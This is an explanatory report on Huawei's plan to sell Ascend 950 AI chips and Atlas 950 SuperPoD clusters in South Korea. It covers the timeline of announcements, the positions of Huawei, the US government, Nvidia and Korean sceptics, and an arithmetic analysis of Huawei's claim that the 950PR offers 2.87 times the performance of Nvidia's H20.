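# Huawei's plan to sell Ascend 950 AI systems in South Korea

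## What Huawei plans to sell in South Korea, and what has happened so far

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, wants to sell its Ascend 950 AI chips in South Korea, along with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a very large computer it builds from them. It offers both as an alternative to Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. Huawei's Korean subsidiary announced the aim in Seoul in December 2025, and in July 2026 a Korean trade newspaper reported a detailed sales plan, with a launch in the fourth quarter. By early December 2026, Huawei had told a Korean audience that sales were under way, but nobody had publicly named a Korean customer or installation.

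The subsidiary, Huawei Korea, has operated since 2012. According to 방 (2026), in *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파*, it employs about 220 people, 84% of them local staff, and its main customers are telecoms carriers, internet companies, banks, schools and hospitals. Huawei pushed hard into Korean network equipment around 2013, when the country's three mobile carriers were racing to build LTE (fourth-generation) networks. It undercut the market leaders, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and LG Uplus, one of the carriers, bought from it before its rivals did, despite worries about security. 권 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략*, sees much the same strategy in the plan for AI chips. Buyers are again competing for expensive equipment, this time from a supplier with 80 to 90% of the market, and Huawei is again offering a cheaper option.

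### The chips and the system

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs), after their original use, and Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs).

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, by running enormous amounts of data through the model and correcting the numbers a little at a time. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A bank that wants to run a customer-service chatbot on another company's model needs chips only for inference. A company that wants to build its own large model also needs chips for training, usually a great many of them working on one job for weeks.

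Both kinds of work need fast memory. An accelerator can only multiply numbers that have reached it, and a large model's parameters do not fit on the chip itself, so a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory is idle much of the time. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and put the stack right beside the accelerator. This is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

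The speed of an accelerator also depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. The FP8 and FP4 formats use 8 bits and 4 bits per number. Eight bits allow 256 patterns and four bits only 16, so FP4 is much less precise, but a chip can process more FP4 numbers per second and hold twice as many in the same memory. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, an analyst firm's account of Huawei's annual conference, gives the planned speed of one Ascend 950 chip as 1 petaflop in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A quoted speed is therefore not very useful to a buyer without its number format.

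The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. Huawei designed the 950PR for inference, particularly for recommendation systems and "prefill", the stage when a model reads the user's prompt before answering. Huawei designed the 950DT for training. The two versions use different types of memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 on the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 on the 950DT.

Huawei developed these memory types because US export rules restrict its access to HBM from the established suppliers, including the Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung. Korean coverage tends to describe the memory as Huawei's own, but Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* reports that Huawei assembles it from foreign-sourced dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a memory stack.

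Huawei launched the 950PR first, at its 2026 partner conference in China, along with the Atlas 350, a server card that carries the chip, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*. Mass production reportedly began in April 2026. The 950DT was to follow in the fourth quarter.

SuperPoD is Huawei's name for many accelerators linked so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Engineers have to split a large AI job across thousands of chips, which must then keep exchanging results. At AI Festa, a technology fair in Seoul, in October 2026, Huawei's technology chief for Asia-Pacific said that 100,000 cards working on a model with 10 trillion parameters would spend only about 44% of their time computing and the rest communicating (박, 2026, *100조 파라미터 시대…화웨이, 수천개 칩 ‘한 대처럼’ 묶는다*). Huawei gave this figure in a talk promoting its own remedy, but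 the problem is well known to people who build large AI systems.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced in September 2025, is built from up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Huawei Korea used the looser term "cluster", which means any group of accelerators connected by a network, when it first described its offer.

### December 2025: a "second option"

At Huawei Day 2025, a press conference in Seoul on 26 December 2025, Huawei Korea's chief executive, Balian Wang (spelled Valian in some outlets), said the company planned to launch AI computing cards and data-centre products in Korea in 2026. According to the English version of The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year*, the purpose was to give Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia".

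How firm the plan was depends a little on the translation. The Asia Business Daily reports that Wang plans to "officially launch" cards and data-centre products, and that the chip "is expected to be" the Ascend 950. In Financial News' *Huawei Considers Launching AI Accelerators in Korea* (2025), Wang names the Ascend 950 series but only "hopes" to launch it. Together, these amount to a public commitment to sell AI hardware in 2026 and a somewhat weaker one to the Ascend 950. *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대* (남궁, 2025) adds that Huawei Korea would bring the chip to the country when global supply began.

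Wang was more definite that Huawei would sell its chips only in clusters, with networking, storage and software included, and not one by one, as Wang says Nvidia does. Wang also thought Huawei might not need local partners, since it could assemble and service the systems itself. Selling a package lets Huawei use the network and storage equipment it already makes, and shifts the comparison with Nvidia away from single chips. Financial News reports the company's view that linking thousands of Ascend chips brings performance to a level comparable with Nvidia's.

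남궁 reported that Huawei Korea was already discussing the supply of Ascend 950 clusters with a number of Korean companies, but did not name them. Huawei also intended to sell Ascend chips in Malaysia in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea*, which draws on several Korean reports.

### July 2026: the newspaper report

Most of what people repeat about the plan comes from one article, *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026), published by the Korean trade daily ETNews on 1 July 2026. Citing people in the industry, 정 reported that the launch was planned for the fourth quarter of the year, and that Huawei Korea had completed contracts with distributors and moved on to technical training and working out prices. The company was also considering a separate brand name for the Korean market. The 950PR, the 950DT and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD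 would probably arrive together.

정 said there were two distributors but named only SK Shieldus, a Korean security company that already handled Huawei products. A few days later, Tom's Hardware retold the story and named the other as Hansol PNS.

Huawei's plan had changed in two ways since Wang's press conference in December. The company had intended to sell only whole clusters, but by July it would sell single chips too. It also had two local partners, which Wang had thought might be unnecessary. Huawei has not explained the changes, as far as is publicly known, but a plausible reading is that they are connected. A supplier can build a few large systems for a few large customers on its own, but to sell cards and servers to banks and universities it needs a partner with local sales staff and engineers. This suggests that Huawei or its distributors expected at least some of the Korean demand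 to come in small orders.

ETNews also described Huawei's sales pitch, which TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* summarises in English. Huawei would present the system as cheaper than Nvidia's, based on a claim that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export limits. It would point to Chinese technology companies that already used the 950PR, including for DeepSeek's V4 model. It would also stress better compatibility with CUDA, the software layer that programs for Nvidia chips run on. Industry observers still expected resistance, because of Korean sensitivity about Chinese technology and because the chips might use more power.

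According to the body of the article, Huawei Korea was drawing up a sales strategy with a fourth-quarter launch as its target, though people often cite the article as Huawei's launch announcement. The confusion probably began with 정's opening, which stated flatly that Huawei would launch the chips in the fourth quarter. Other trade journalists treated the launch as a plan at the time. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, wrote on 3 July that Huawei was "reportedly preparing" to launch. The company's only statement in its own name was still Wang's from December, which gave the year 2026 but no quarter. The target also depended on the 950DT, which did not yet exist as a product. If that chip was delayed in China, Huawei would have to delay a joint Korean launch too, or go ahead with only the inference chip.

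The largest configuration that Huawei announced has 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, but a customer could order far fewer. If Huawei does sell single chips, the smallest order is one. The other distortion is in Tom's Hardware's headline, which describes clusters that "pack 8,192 Ascend 950 accelerators per deployment", as if every Korean customer would receive that many. Its own text has "as many as 8,192", and 정 also wrote "up to". The maximum is itself uncertain, since Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 공개* (2026) puts it at 1,024 cards for the generation before the new Atlas 960.

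### Autumn 2026: "in sales"

By September the Atlas 950 SuperPoD was in commercial use in China, according to Xinhua. Huawei's cloud division also planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters over the internet on 30 September in China and 30 November in global markets, as TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported. A cloud launch abroad would not by itself mean that any hardware had reached Korea, because customers could rent time on a cluster in a Huawei data centre elsewhere. Malaysia was considering an older chip, the Ascend 910C, for a government AI project, but Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, found no decision on a supplier.

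At AI Festa in Seoul in October, a week into the target quarter, Huawei's Asia-Pacific technology chief introduced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and spoke of offering customers a choice between on-premises systems and cloud services. The talk, given to an industry audience, would have been a natural occasion to announce a Korean launch, but 박 reported no launch date or customer, only a hope for closer technical exchange with Korean customers and partners.

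The closest thing to an official update came on 24 November 2026, when Winston Jiang, the head of Huawei Korea, spoke at a breakfast meeting for chief information officers. During the question period, an audience member asked when Huawei's Ascend chip would come to Korea. As 방 quoted him, Jiang gave no date and replied only *seiljeu-jung*, the English word "sales" with a Korean ending that marks something as in progress. This could mean that Huawei was already selling the chips or that its staff were looking for buyers.

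The rest of Jiang's talk that morning helps a little in interpreting the reply. Jiang named LG and Samsung as large users of Huawei's storage equipment and Kakao, the internet company, as a large user of its power products. No company appears in 방's account as a customer for Ascend. This is weak evidence that Huawei had no Korean customer for Ascend, because a Korean firm that had bought Chinese AI chips might prefer to keep quiet, and Huawei would presumably oblige. Still, Huawei wants to be taken seriously as a second source, and a first reference customer would help it a good deal. If it had one that was willing to be identified, a talk to professional computer buyers was the place to name it.

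Three days later, *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a pseudonymous article on the Russian technology site iXBT, went further, reporting that Huawei had begun deliveries to South Korea and had moved from preparation to commercial sales. It credits DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper. The report deserves little weight because it gives no buyer, quantity or location, and ETNews had already published its supporting details in July (the distributor agreements, the training, the pricing work and SK Shieldus). "Deliveries" could also mean only a few demonstration cards in a distributor's office, which would be far short of a working SuperPoD.

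As of 5 December 2026, no Ascend 950 installation in South Korea is publicly known, and neither Huawei nor its reported distributors have publicly named a buyer. No Korean report of a formal launch, delay or cancellation has appeared. Huawei has not yet missed the fourth-quarter target that ETNews reported or the year that Wang named, since both run to the end of December.

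## The arguments of Huawei, Washington, Nvidia and the Korean sceptics

Huawei offers its Ascend chips to Korean companies as a way out of dependence on Nvidia. The US government thinks Huawei probably made the chips in breach of American export rules, and it wants its allies to build on American hardware. Nvidia also wants US allies to build on American hardware, but it blames US export limits for much of Huawei's growth. People in the South Korean industry doubt that companies there will want Chinese chips while they can buy others.

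### Huawei's case

Huawei's argument begins with the disadvantages of having only one supplier. Nvidia's chips are scarce and expensive, and a semiconductor industry source told 권 that companies increasingly feared falling behind in AI if they could not buy chips quickly. A buyer in that position has to accept whatever price and delivery date Nvidia offers. A second supplier would shorten the wait for companies that switched and give those that stayed with Nvidia more bargaining power. Zuhair, in *Huawei Now Looks to Expand AI Chip Sales Beyond China*, thought Huawei was mainly after customers who could not get Nvidia's hardware.

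Huawei argues that the speed of a SuperPoD depends on its network, storage and software as well as its chips. In its view, a company that makes all of these can design them to work together, and can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Huawei does not claim that its chip is better than Nvidia's best. According to TrendForce, the 950PR trails the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip.

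Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* gives the example of CloudMatrix, a system Huawei built from its previous-generation 910C chips. CloudMatrix links five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent, and Forrester estimates that each is about 33% slower than Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Huawei's system would therefore have about 3.3 times the total arithmetic power. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a 910C reached only about a third of a Blackwell chip's speed, which would lower the total to about 1.7 times that of Nvidia's system. Neither total accounts for the time chips spend exchanging results or the electricity they use.

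A large system also has to keep working when parts of it fail. If each chip failed once in five years, a machine with 8,192 chips would lose one about every five hours, and a training job that runs for weeks cannot start over each time. Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, and advertises it partly on its reliability. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei designed the service to sustain a training run for 40 days and to recover from a failure within ten minutes. Huawei also claims that better scheduling, caching and algorithms let it process 20% more text than its previous generation. These are Huawei's own figures for a service that its engineers run, and a Korean customer with a system on its own premises might not match them.

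권 expected Huawei to charge half of Nvidia's price or less, and to present this as a lower total cost of ownership, meaning the cost of buying a system and running it over its whole life. In TrendForce's summary of the sales pitch, the claim is 2.87 times the H20's performance at only about a quarter of the cost. If both numbers compare the same two chips, Huawei is offering more than 11 times as much inference for the same money. Few buyers would believe that without a test, but the price argument would hold with much weaker numbers. A chip that is half as fast as its rival and costs a third as much is still better value if the customer has the space and power for twice as many.

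Customers would also have to convert software that they wrote for CUDA. To address this, Huawei announced in 2025 that it would open the source code of CANN, the software layer on which programs run on Ascend chips. It also plans to spend 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) a year for five years on open-source computing and on attracting developers. The IEEE Communications Society quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, as saying, "If it's widely used, an ecosystem will emerge". Sales in Korea would therefore bring Huawei revenue and also increase the number of engineers who can program its chips.

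Huawei can reply to buyers who are nervous about a Chinese supplier that South Korea already relies on its equipment. At the breakfast meeting in November 2026, 방 reported, Winston Jiang said that Huawei was a main supplier of 5G base stations in the Seoul area and that large Korean companies used its storage and power products. Jiang also said Huawei spent 121 billion yuan (about $18 billion), or 26% of revenue, on research in the first half of the year. That spending gives customers who commit to a new kind of chip some assurance that Huawei will still be improving it in five years.

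### Washington's case

The US government has a legal objection and a strategic one. The legal objection rests on American export rules, which cover some goods that companies make abroad with American technology. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, warned about Ascend chips. Peddie's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* reports that BIS thought Huawei had probably developed and produced the chips in breach of those rules. Companies that used them anywhere without authorisation therefore risked fines, criminal charges and the loss of export privileges.

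Huawei announced the Ascend 950 a few months after the warning. The argument also applies to the new chip if Huawei again relied on American technology without a licence.

The penalty a large Korean exporter would fear most is losing its export privileges, because that could cut it off from American technology its main business needs. On this argument, a buyer could be deterred without being sure that the chips are illegal. If choosing Ascend would save a company 10 billion won but punishment by Washington would cost it 1 trillion won, a 1% chance of punishment would cancel the saving.

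Washington can now also point to reports about smuggled memory. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which reported that smugglers hide high-bandwidth memory in decoy processors and bring it into China through Hong Kong. According to the same account, Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory for its AI chips. If smuggled memory ends up in Ascend products, a foreign customer could be buying hardware that involved a violation in obtaining the memory, in addition to any in making the processor. But the account does not establish that Huawei would ship such memory to Korea.

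Washington would have a strategic objection even if every Ascend chip were legal. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House urged the United States to export its full range of AI technology, from chips to applications, to its allies, and warned that they would turn to America's rivals if it failed to meet their demand. An executive order that month made it US policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI technology from America's adversaries. The reasoning is that a foreign customer helps to pay for Huawei's next chip, and that the customer's engineers learn to program for CANN instead of CUDA, which makes Ascend an easier choice for the next customer. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) describes the Ascend line as central to Beijing's effort to make China's AI industry self-reliant, so an ally that bought it would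 be contributing to that effort.

Washington also regards Huawei as a security risk. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, which is why American officials spent years urging allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Huawei denies that it spies for the Chinese government. An accelerator in a data centre is less exposed than a telephone network, because its owner can disconnect it from the internet. But Huawei also wants to supply the network, storage, software and maintenance, and each of these would give a hostile supplier another way to copy data or shut the system down.

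### Nvidia's case

Nvidia wants Korean companies to buy from it, but its public argument has mostly been with the US government. Peddie quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, as saying at a 2025 event in Los Angeles: "If we stop participating in a market, someone else will step in."

Nvidia argues that American export controls help Huawei. Chinese companies will buy accelerators from someone, it says, and if the controls keep Nvidia out, much of the money will go to Huawei, which will spend it on better chips. Chinese programmers who would have written for Nvidia's CUDA platform will write for Huawei's CANN instead and fix its faults. Protected from Nvidia's competition in China, Huawei will eventually have a product good enough to sell abroad. In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's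 share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years.

Huang expects the next stage to resemble Huawei's expansion in 5G, when it won customers around the world with cheaper equipment. Zuhair reports that Huang compares the AI version to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power stations in other countries. Huawei's recent activity partly fits this description. Besides its Korean plan and the interest from Malaysia, Huawei was considering Ascend deployments in Latin America in June 2026, Patrick reports. These are mostly intentions, however, and the 5G expansion involved equipment that Huawei could make in very large quantities.

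The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) similarly argued in late November that the controls are holding back Chinese AI for now but speeding up Huawei's progress towards self-reliance. This argument is easier to defend than Huang's because the article acknowledges that the controls do some of what Washington intended.

The limits that Huang complains about mainly restrict Nvidia's sales to China. The argument is that they protected Huawei's home market, which made the company strong enough to try selling in South Korea. This argument does not depend on Washington having stopped Nvidia from selling in South Korea, which is an American ally and a large Nvidia customer.

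Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as president, chief executive and director, but its board restored him to all three posts on 23 November 2026. The board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, links the resignation to press reports about Huang's ties to an executive at a Singapore company, who allegedly helped Nvidia's chips reach China. An independent committee is still investigating a foreign intelligence effort that reportedly targeted Huang, and Nvidia has set up a separate committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. The episode probably makes Huang a less persuasive advocate for looser controls in Washington, at least until the investigation ends, though it doesn't affect the logic of the argument about Huawei.

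### The Korean sceptics

The Korean doubts come mostly from unnamed industry sources cited by ETNews and are more practical than Washington's. The main one is the burden of adopting Chinese products, which 정 called a likely obstacle to Huawei's success. A manager who buys from Huawei may have to justify the decision to the board, to customers whose data the system will hold, and to American business partners, and will take the blame if anything goes wrong. Managers who buy from Nvidia rarely have to justify their choice, so Huawei's price must be low enough to make up for the added effort and risk.

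The next concern is heat and power use. Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, which a data centre must use more electricity to remove. This is awkward for Huawei, which makes up for slower chips by using more of them. If a customer needs three Ascend chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, and each draws half as much power, the customer's power use rises by half. Financial News reports that Huawei claims its clusters are comparable with Nvidia's in power efficiency too, so the two sides disagree about something that anyone with a working system could measure.

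The sceptics can also question whether a Huawei system would end a customer's dependence on one supplier. 권 points out that a customer who buys whole clusters relies more heavily on Huawei and may find it hard to leave. Nvidia's customers have the same problem with CUDA. A company that moved from Nvidia to a complete Huawei system would pay to convert its software and end up with another dominant supplier, which is under American sanctions. Huawei's promise of a second option is most convincing for a company that can afford to run both systems.

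Lastly, Korean buyers have other choices. Nvidia agreed in late 2025 to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and several large companies, and Darth Sahara reports that Nvidia plans to expand further in the country with local chipmakers. Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI also design and sell AI accelerators for inference. A Korean bank that wants cheaper inference and less dependence on Nvidia can buy from them without worrying about Washington or Chinese technology. Huawei would have to beat these companies on quality or price too, but it has published comparisons only with Nvidia.

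### Where they agree, and what divides them

Washington and Nvidia both want Korean data centres to run on American chips. Around the time BIS warned about Ascend, it also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and limited chip exports even to some friendly ones. Huang welcomed the withdrawal.

Washington and Nvidia disagree over China, and much of the dispute depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or of manufacturing capacity. If it is short of customers, Huang is right that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei the customers it needs. If it is short of capacity, extra demand will not produce many extra chips, at least for some years. US officials have leaned towards the second view. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told a congressional committee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all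 of them within China. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, likewise identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Huang could still be right even if capacity is short today, because guaranteed customers would give Huawei a good reason to invest in new factories.

Nvidia and the defenders of the US export limits both have a stake in how good the Ascend 950 is judged to be, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Although Nvidia competes directly with Huawei, Huang has warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the company, and Nvidia's case against the limits depends on Huawei being strong. Defenders of the limits have an incentive to describe Huawei as weak, because a weak Huawei is evidence that the controls work.

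Huawei's opponents do not need to win every point, because a single serious failure could sink the plan. A cheap, fast chip is of no use to a Korean company that cannot legally use it or cannot get it delivered. Huawei needs reasonably good answers to all of the following questions:

- **Performance.** Huawei compares the 950PR with the weakened H20, while Korean companies can buy Nvidia's full-strength chips. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. What does the figure of 2.87 times measure, and does it matter to a buyer outside China?
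- **Scale.** How much of the combined speed of thousands of linked chips does a customer actually get, and would a Korean customer order a system large enough to benefit?
- **Cost.** Is the system still cheaper after the customer has paid for electricity, cooling, software conversion and maintenance?
- **Legality.** Does the American view of the earlier Ascend chips extend to the 950, and can Washington enforce it against a Korean company that uses the chips in Korea?
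- **Politics.** If the purchase is lawful, would the Korean government or a company's American partners still object strongly enough to prevent it?
- **Supply.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's output this year, measured in computing power. Would Huawei send any of that to South Korea while Chinese customers are waiting?
- **Demand.** Are there Korean companies that want a second supplier enough to choose Huawei over a Korean chipmaker, or over a longer wait for Nvidia?

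## What the claim of 2.87 times the Nvidia H20 measures

Huawei's best-known performance claim for the 950PR, that it has 2.87 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, is very probably the ratio of the two chips' specified top speeds in FP16, a format with 16 bits per number. If so, it was calculated from specifications rather than measured by running a model. By the time the figure reached South Korea, it was being described as "inference performance", which depends on memory as well as arithmetic, and the 950PR's memory is much slower than the H20's.

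### Where the figure comes from

Huawei launched the Atlas 350, the card that carries the 950PR, on 20 March 2026. Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend computing business, said the card reaches 1.56 petaflops in FP4, roughly 2.8 times the speed of the H20, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 2.87, also for FP4, and notes that nobody can verify the comparison because the H20 has no native FP4 arithmetic.

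The 2.87 ratio matches the chips' FP16 speeds, which Huawei lists as 0.425 petaflops for the Atlas 350 and Nvidia lists as 0.148 for the H20. Comparing both chips in FP8 gives 2.7. Dividing the Atlas 350's FP4 speed of 1.56 petaflops by the H20's fastest speed, 0.296 petaflops in FP8, gives about 5.3.

Huawei does not appear to have publicly explained the calculation, but a match to two decimal places is unlikely to be a coincidence. Huawei seems to have calculated another figure from the launch in a similar way. TrendForce reports that the new chip has 1.16 times the H20's memory, and 112 GB divided by 96 GB is just under 1.17.

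A measured result would come with the name of the model, the length of the prompts and answers, and the number of users served at once. Neither TrendForce nor Tom's Hardware reports any of these for the 2.87 figure. The closest thing to a measurement is a claim, which TrendForce cites from the Chinese site Mydrivers, that the 950PR can generate multimodal output, such as pictures or video, up to 60% faster than the H20. That work usually involves a lot of arithmetic and should suit the 950PR, but the claimed maximum is still only 1.6 times the H20's speed, well below 2.87.

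One Chinese analysis that TrendForce cites described the launch figure as nearly three times the H20's single-card compute, which fits the specifications. ETNews and the English articles based on its report called the figure inference performance. It is unclear whether Huawei Korea or ETNews changed the wording.

Huawei had also compared an earlier system with the H20. In September 2025 its cloud division said that CloudMatrix384, which uses the older 910C chip, delivered three to four times the H20's inference performance per card, as AAP's *Huawei Cloud* reported. That is higher than the 2.87 times claimed for the new chip. The two figures probably measure different things, but the new chip is slower than the 910C in some respects. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C's memory bandwidth at 3.2 TB/s, twice what Huawei planned for the 950PR. The 910C also delivers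 about 0.78 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), nearly double the Atlas 350's figure. Huawei designed the 950PR to be cheap and to work in FP8 and FP4, so a customer whose software still runs in FP16 would gain little from it.

### The chips on paper

The products Huawei now lists fall short of the targets it announced for the Ascend 950 in September 2025. The table gives arithmetic speed in petaflops. Nvidia often quotes figures twice as high in its brochures, but those apply only when a model's parameters contain zeros in a particular pattern, so the table uses the lower ones. South Korea's government bought mostly B200s, which are Blackwell chips, and some H200s in its 2025 GPU programme.

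| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 2025 roadmap | not given | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 0.425 | 0.804 | 1.56 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| 950DT, 2025 roadmap | not given | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| 950DT, in the Atlas 650E server | 0.425 | 0.804 | 1.56 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.148 | 0.296 | none | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
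| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 GB | about 8 TB/s |

The second 950DT row comes from Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*, a product page for a server with eight of the chips. Dividing the page's totals for the whole server by eight gives exactly the same arithmetic speeds as the Atlas 350. This is expected because the 950PR and the 950DT use the same silicon and differ mainly in their memory.

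The Atlas 350 has 22% less FP4 speed and an eighth less memory than the roadmap promised. Four linked cards would hold 448 GB, compared with the planned maximum of 512 GB that Forrester described. Shan and Patel (2026) give the likely reason in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a report for SemiAnalysis. Only some of the silicon and memory that Huawei makes meets the target specification, so the company sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker silicon. They report that Nvidia grades only the silicon.

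The better of the two 950PR grades in Huawei's technical description reaches only 1.78 petaflops in FP4, and the best 950DT reaches about 2. A Korean price quotation that lists only "Ascend 950" would therefore not specify the chip's performance, and a buyer would need to ask for the grade.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory once, use it on thousands of tokens, and spend nearly all its time on arithmetic.

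In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. It must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. It does very little arithmetic with each parameter, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote that set out the roadmap, Xu (2025) gave this difference as the reason for making two chips. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth, so Huawei could use cheaper memory in the 950PR. Huawei gave the 950DT fast memory for decode and training.

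Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To generate each token, a chip must read all 40 GB, so its speed for a single user cannot exceed its memory bandwidth divided by 40 GB. That limit is 35 tokens per second for the Atlas 350, which has a bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second. It is 100 for the H20, 120 for the H200 and about 200 for the B200. The Atlas 350's limit at decode is therefore about a third of the H20's, despite the claim that it has 2.87 times the H20's performance.

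Prefill, by contrast, is faster on the Atlas 350. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 800 trillion operations. At full FP8 speed, this would take the Atlas 350 1.0 seconds and the H20 2.7. Generating a 500-token answer would then take 14.3 seconds on the Atlas 350 and 5 on the H20, bringing the complete request to about 15 and 8 seconds respectively.

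In this example, the Atlas 350 is faster overall only if the prompt is more than about 110 times as long as the answer. Some useful jobs exceed that ratio. Checking a 30,000-token contract for a certain clause and giving a 100-token answer would take about 6 seconds on the Atlas 350 and 9 on the H20. The ratio is far lower in an ordinary chatbot conversation, and usually lower still when a programming assistant writes long stretches of code.

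FP4 helps the Atlas 350 against the H20 only at prefill. At decode, the format helps mainly by shrinking the parameters, from 140 GB to 35 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model in an example that TrendForce relays. The H20 can also store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to a longer format before calculating, so both chips have less to read and the H20 keeps its lead. At prefill, the Atlas 350 can calculate directly in FP4, which raises its advantage from 2.7 to 5.3 times, provided that the model's answers are still good enough at such low precision. With 80 billion parameters in the same 40 GB, the prompt would need to be only about 42 times as long as the answer for the Atlas 350 to come out ahead.

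These figures are upper limits that real systems don't reach. They also assume every token uses every parameter. Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the 40 GB could equally be the active part of a much larger model spread over several chips.

### Serving many users at once

A chip that serves several users together can read each parameter once and use it to compute everyone's next token. This technique, called batching, can reverse the H20's lead at decode. With 32 users, the H20 in the example above could generate up to 3,200 tokens per second in total, and the Atlas 350 only 1,120. But at 37 users the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit, and its total stays at 3,700 tokens per second however many more users join. The Atlas 350 overtakes it at about 106 users and keeps improving until about 290, when it generates about 10,000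 tokens per second. That is 2.7 times the H20's total, close to the 2.87 times that Huawei advertises.

That calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Users share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of the caches too.

If each conversation takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, the Atlas 350 has room for 288 of them once it has loaded the model. Reading its full 112 GB then takes 0.08 seconds, so each user gets 12.5 tokens per second, for a total of 3,600. Huawei's advantage disappears, because the H20 still produces a total of 3,700 tokens per second and reaches that with about 50 users.

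With caches a tenth of that size, the Atlas 350 regains its 2.7-fold lead at about 350 users. The result therefore depends heavily on the model, and some developers are designing models that suit Huawei. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek shrank V4's cache about fiftyfold for texts of a million tokens and designed the model partly with Ascend chips in mind. A Korean internet company that runs V4 for hundreds of simultaneous users might see something like the advertised advantage, but a hospital where ten doctors use a conventional model would probably get about a third of the H20's speed.

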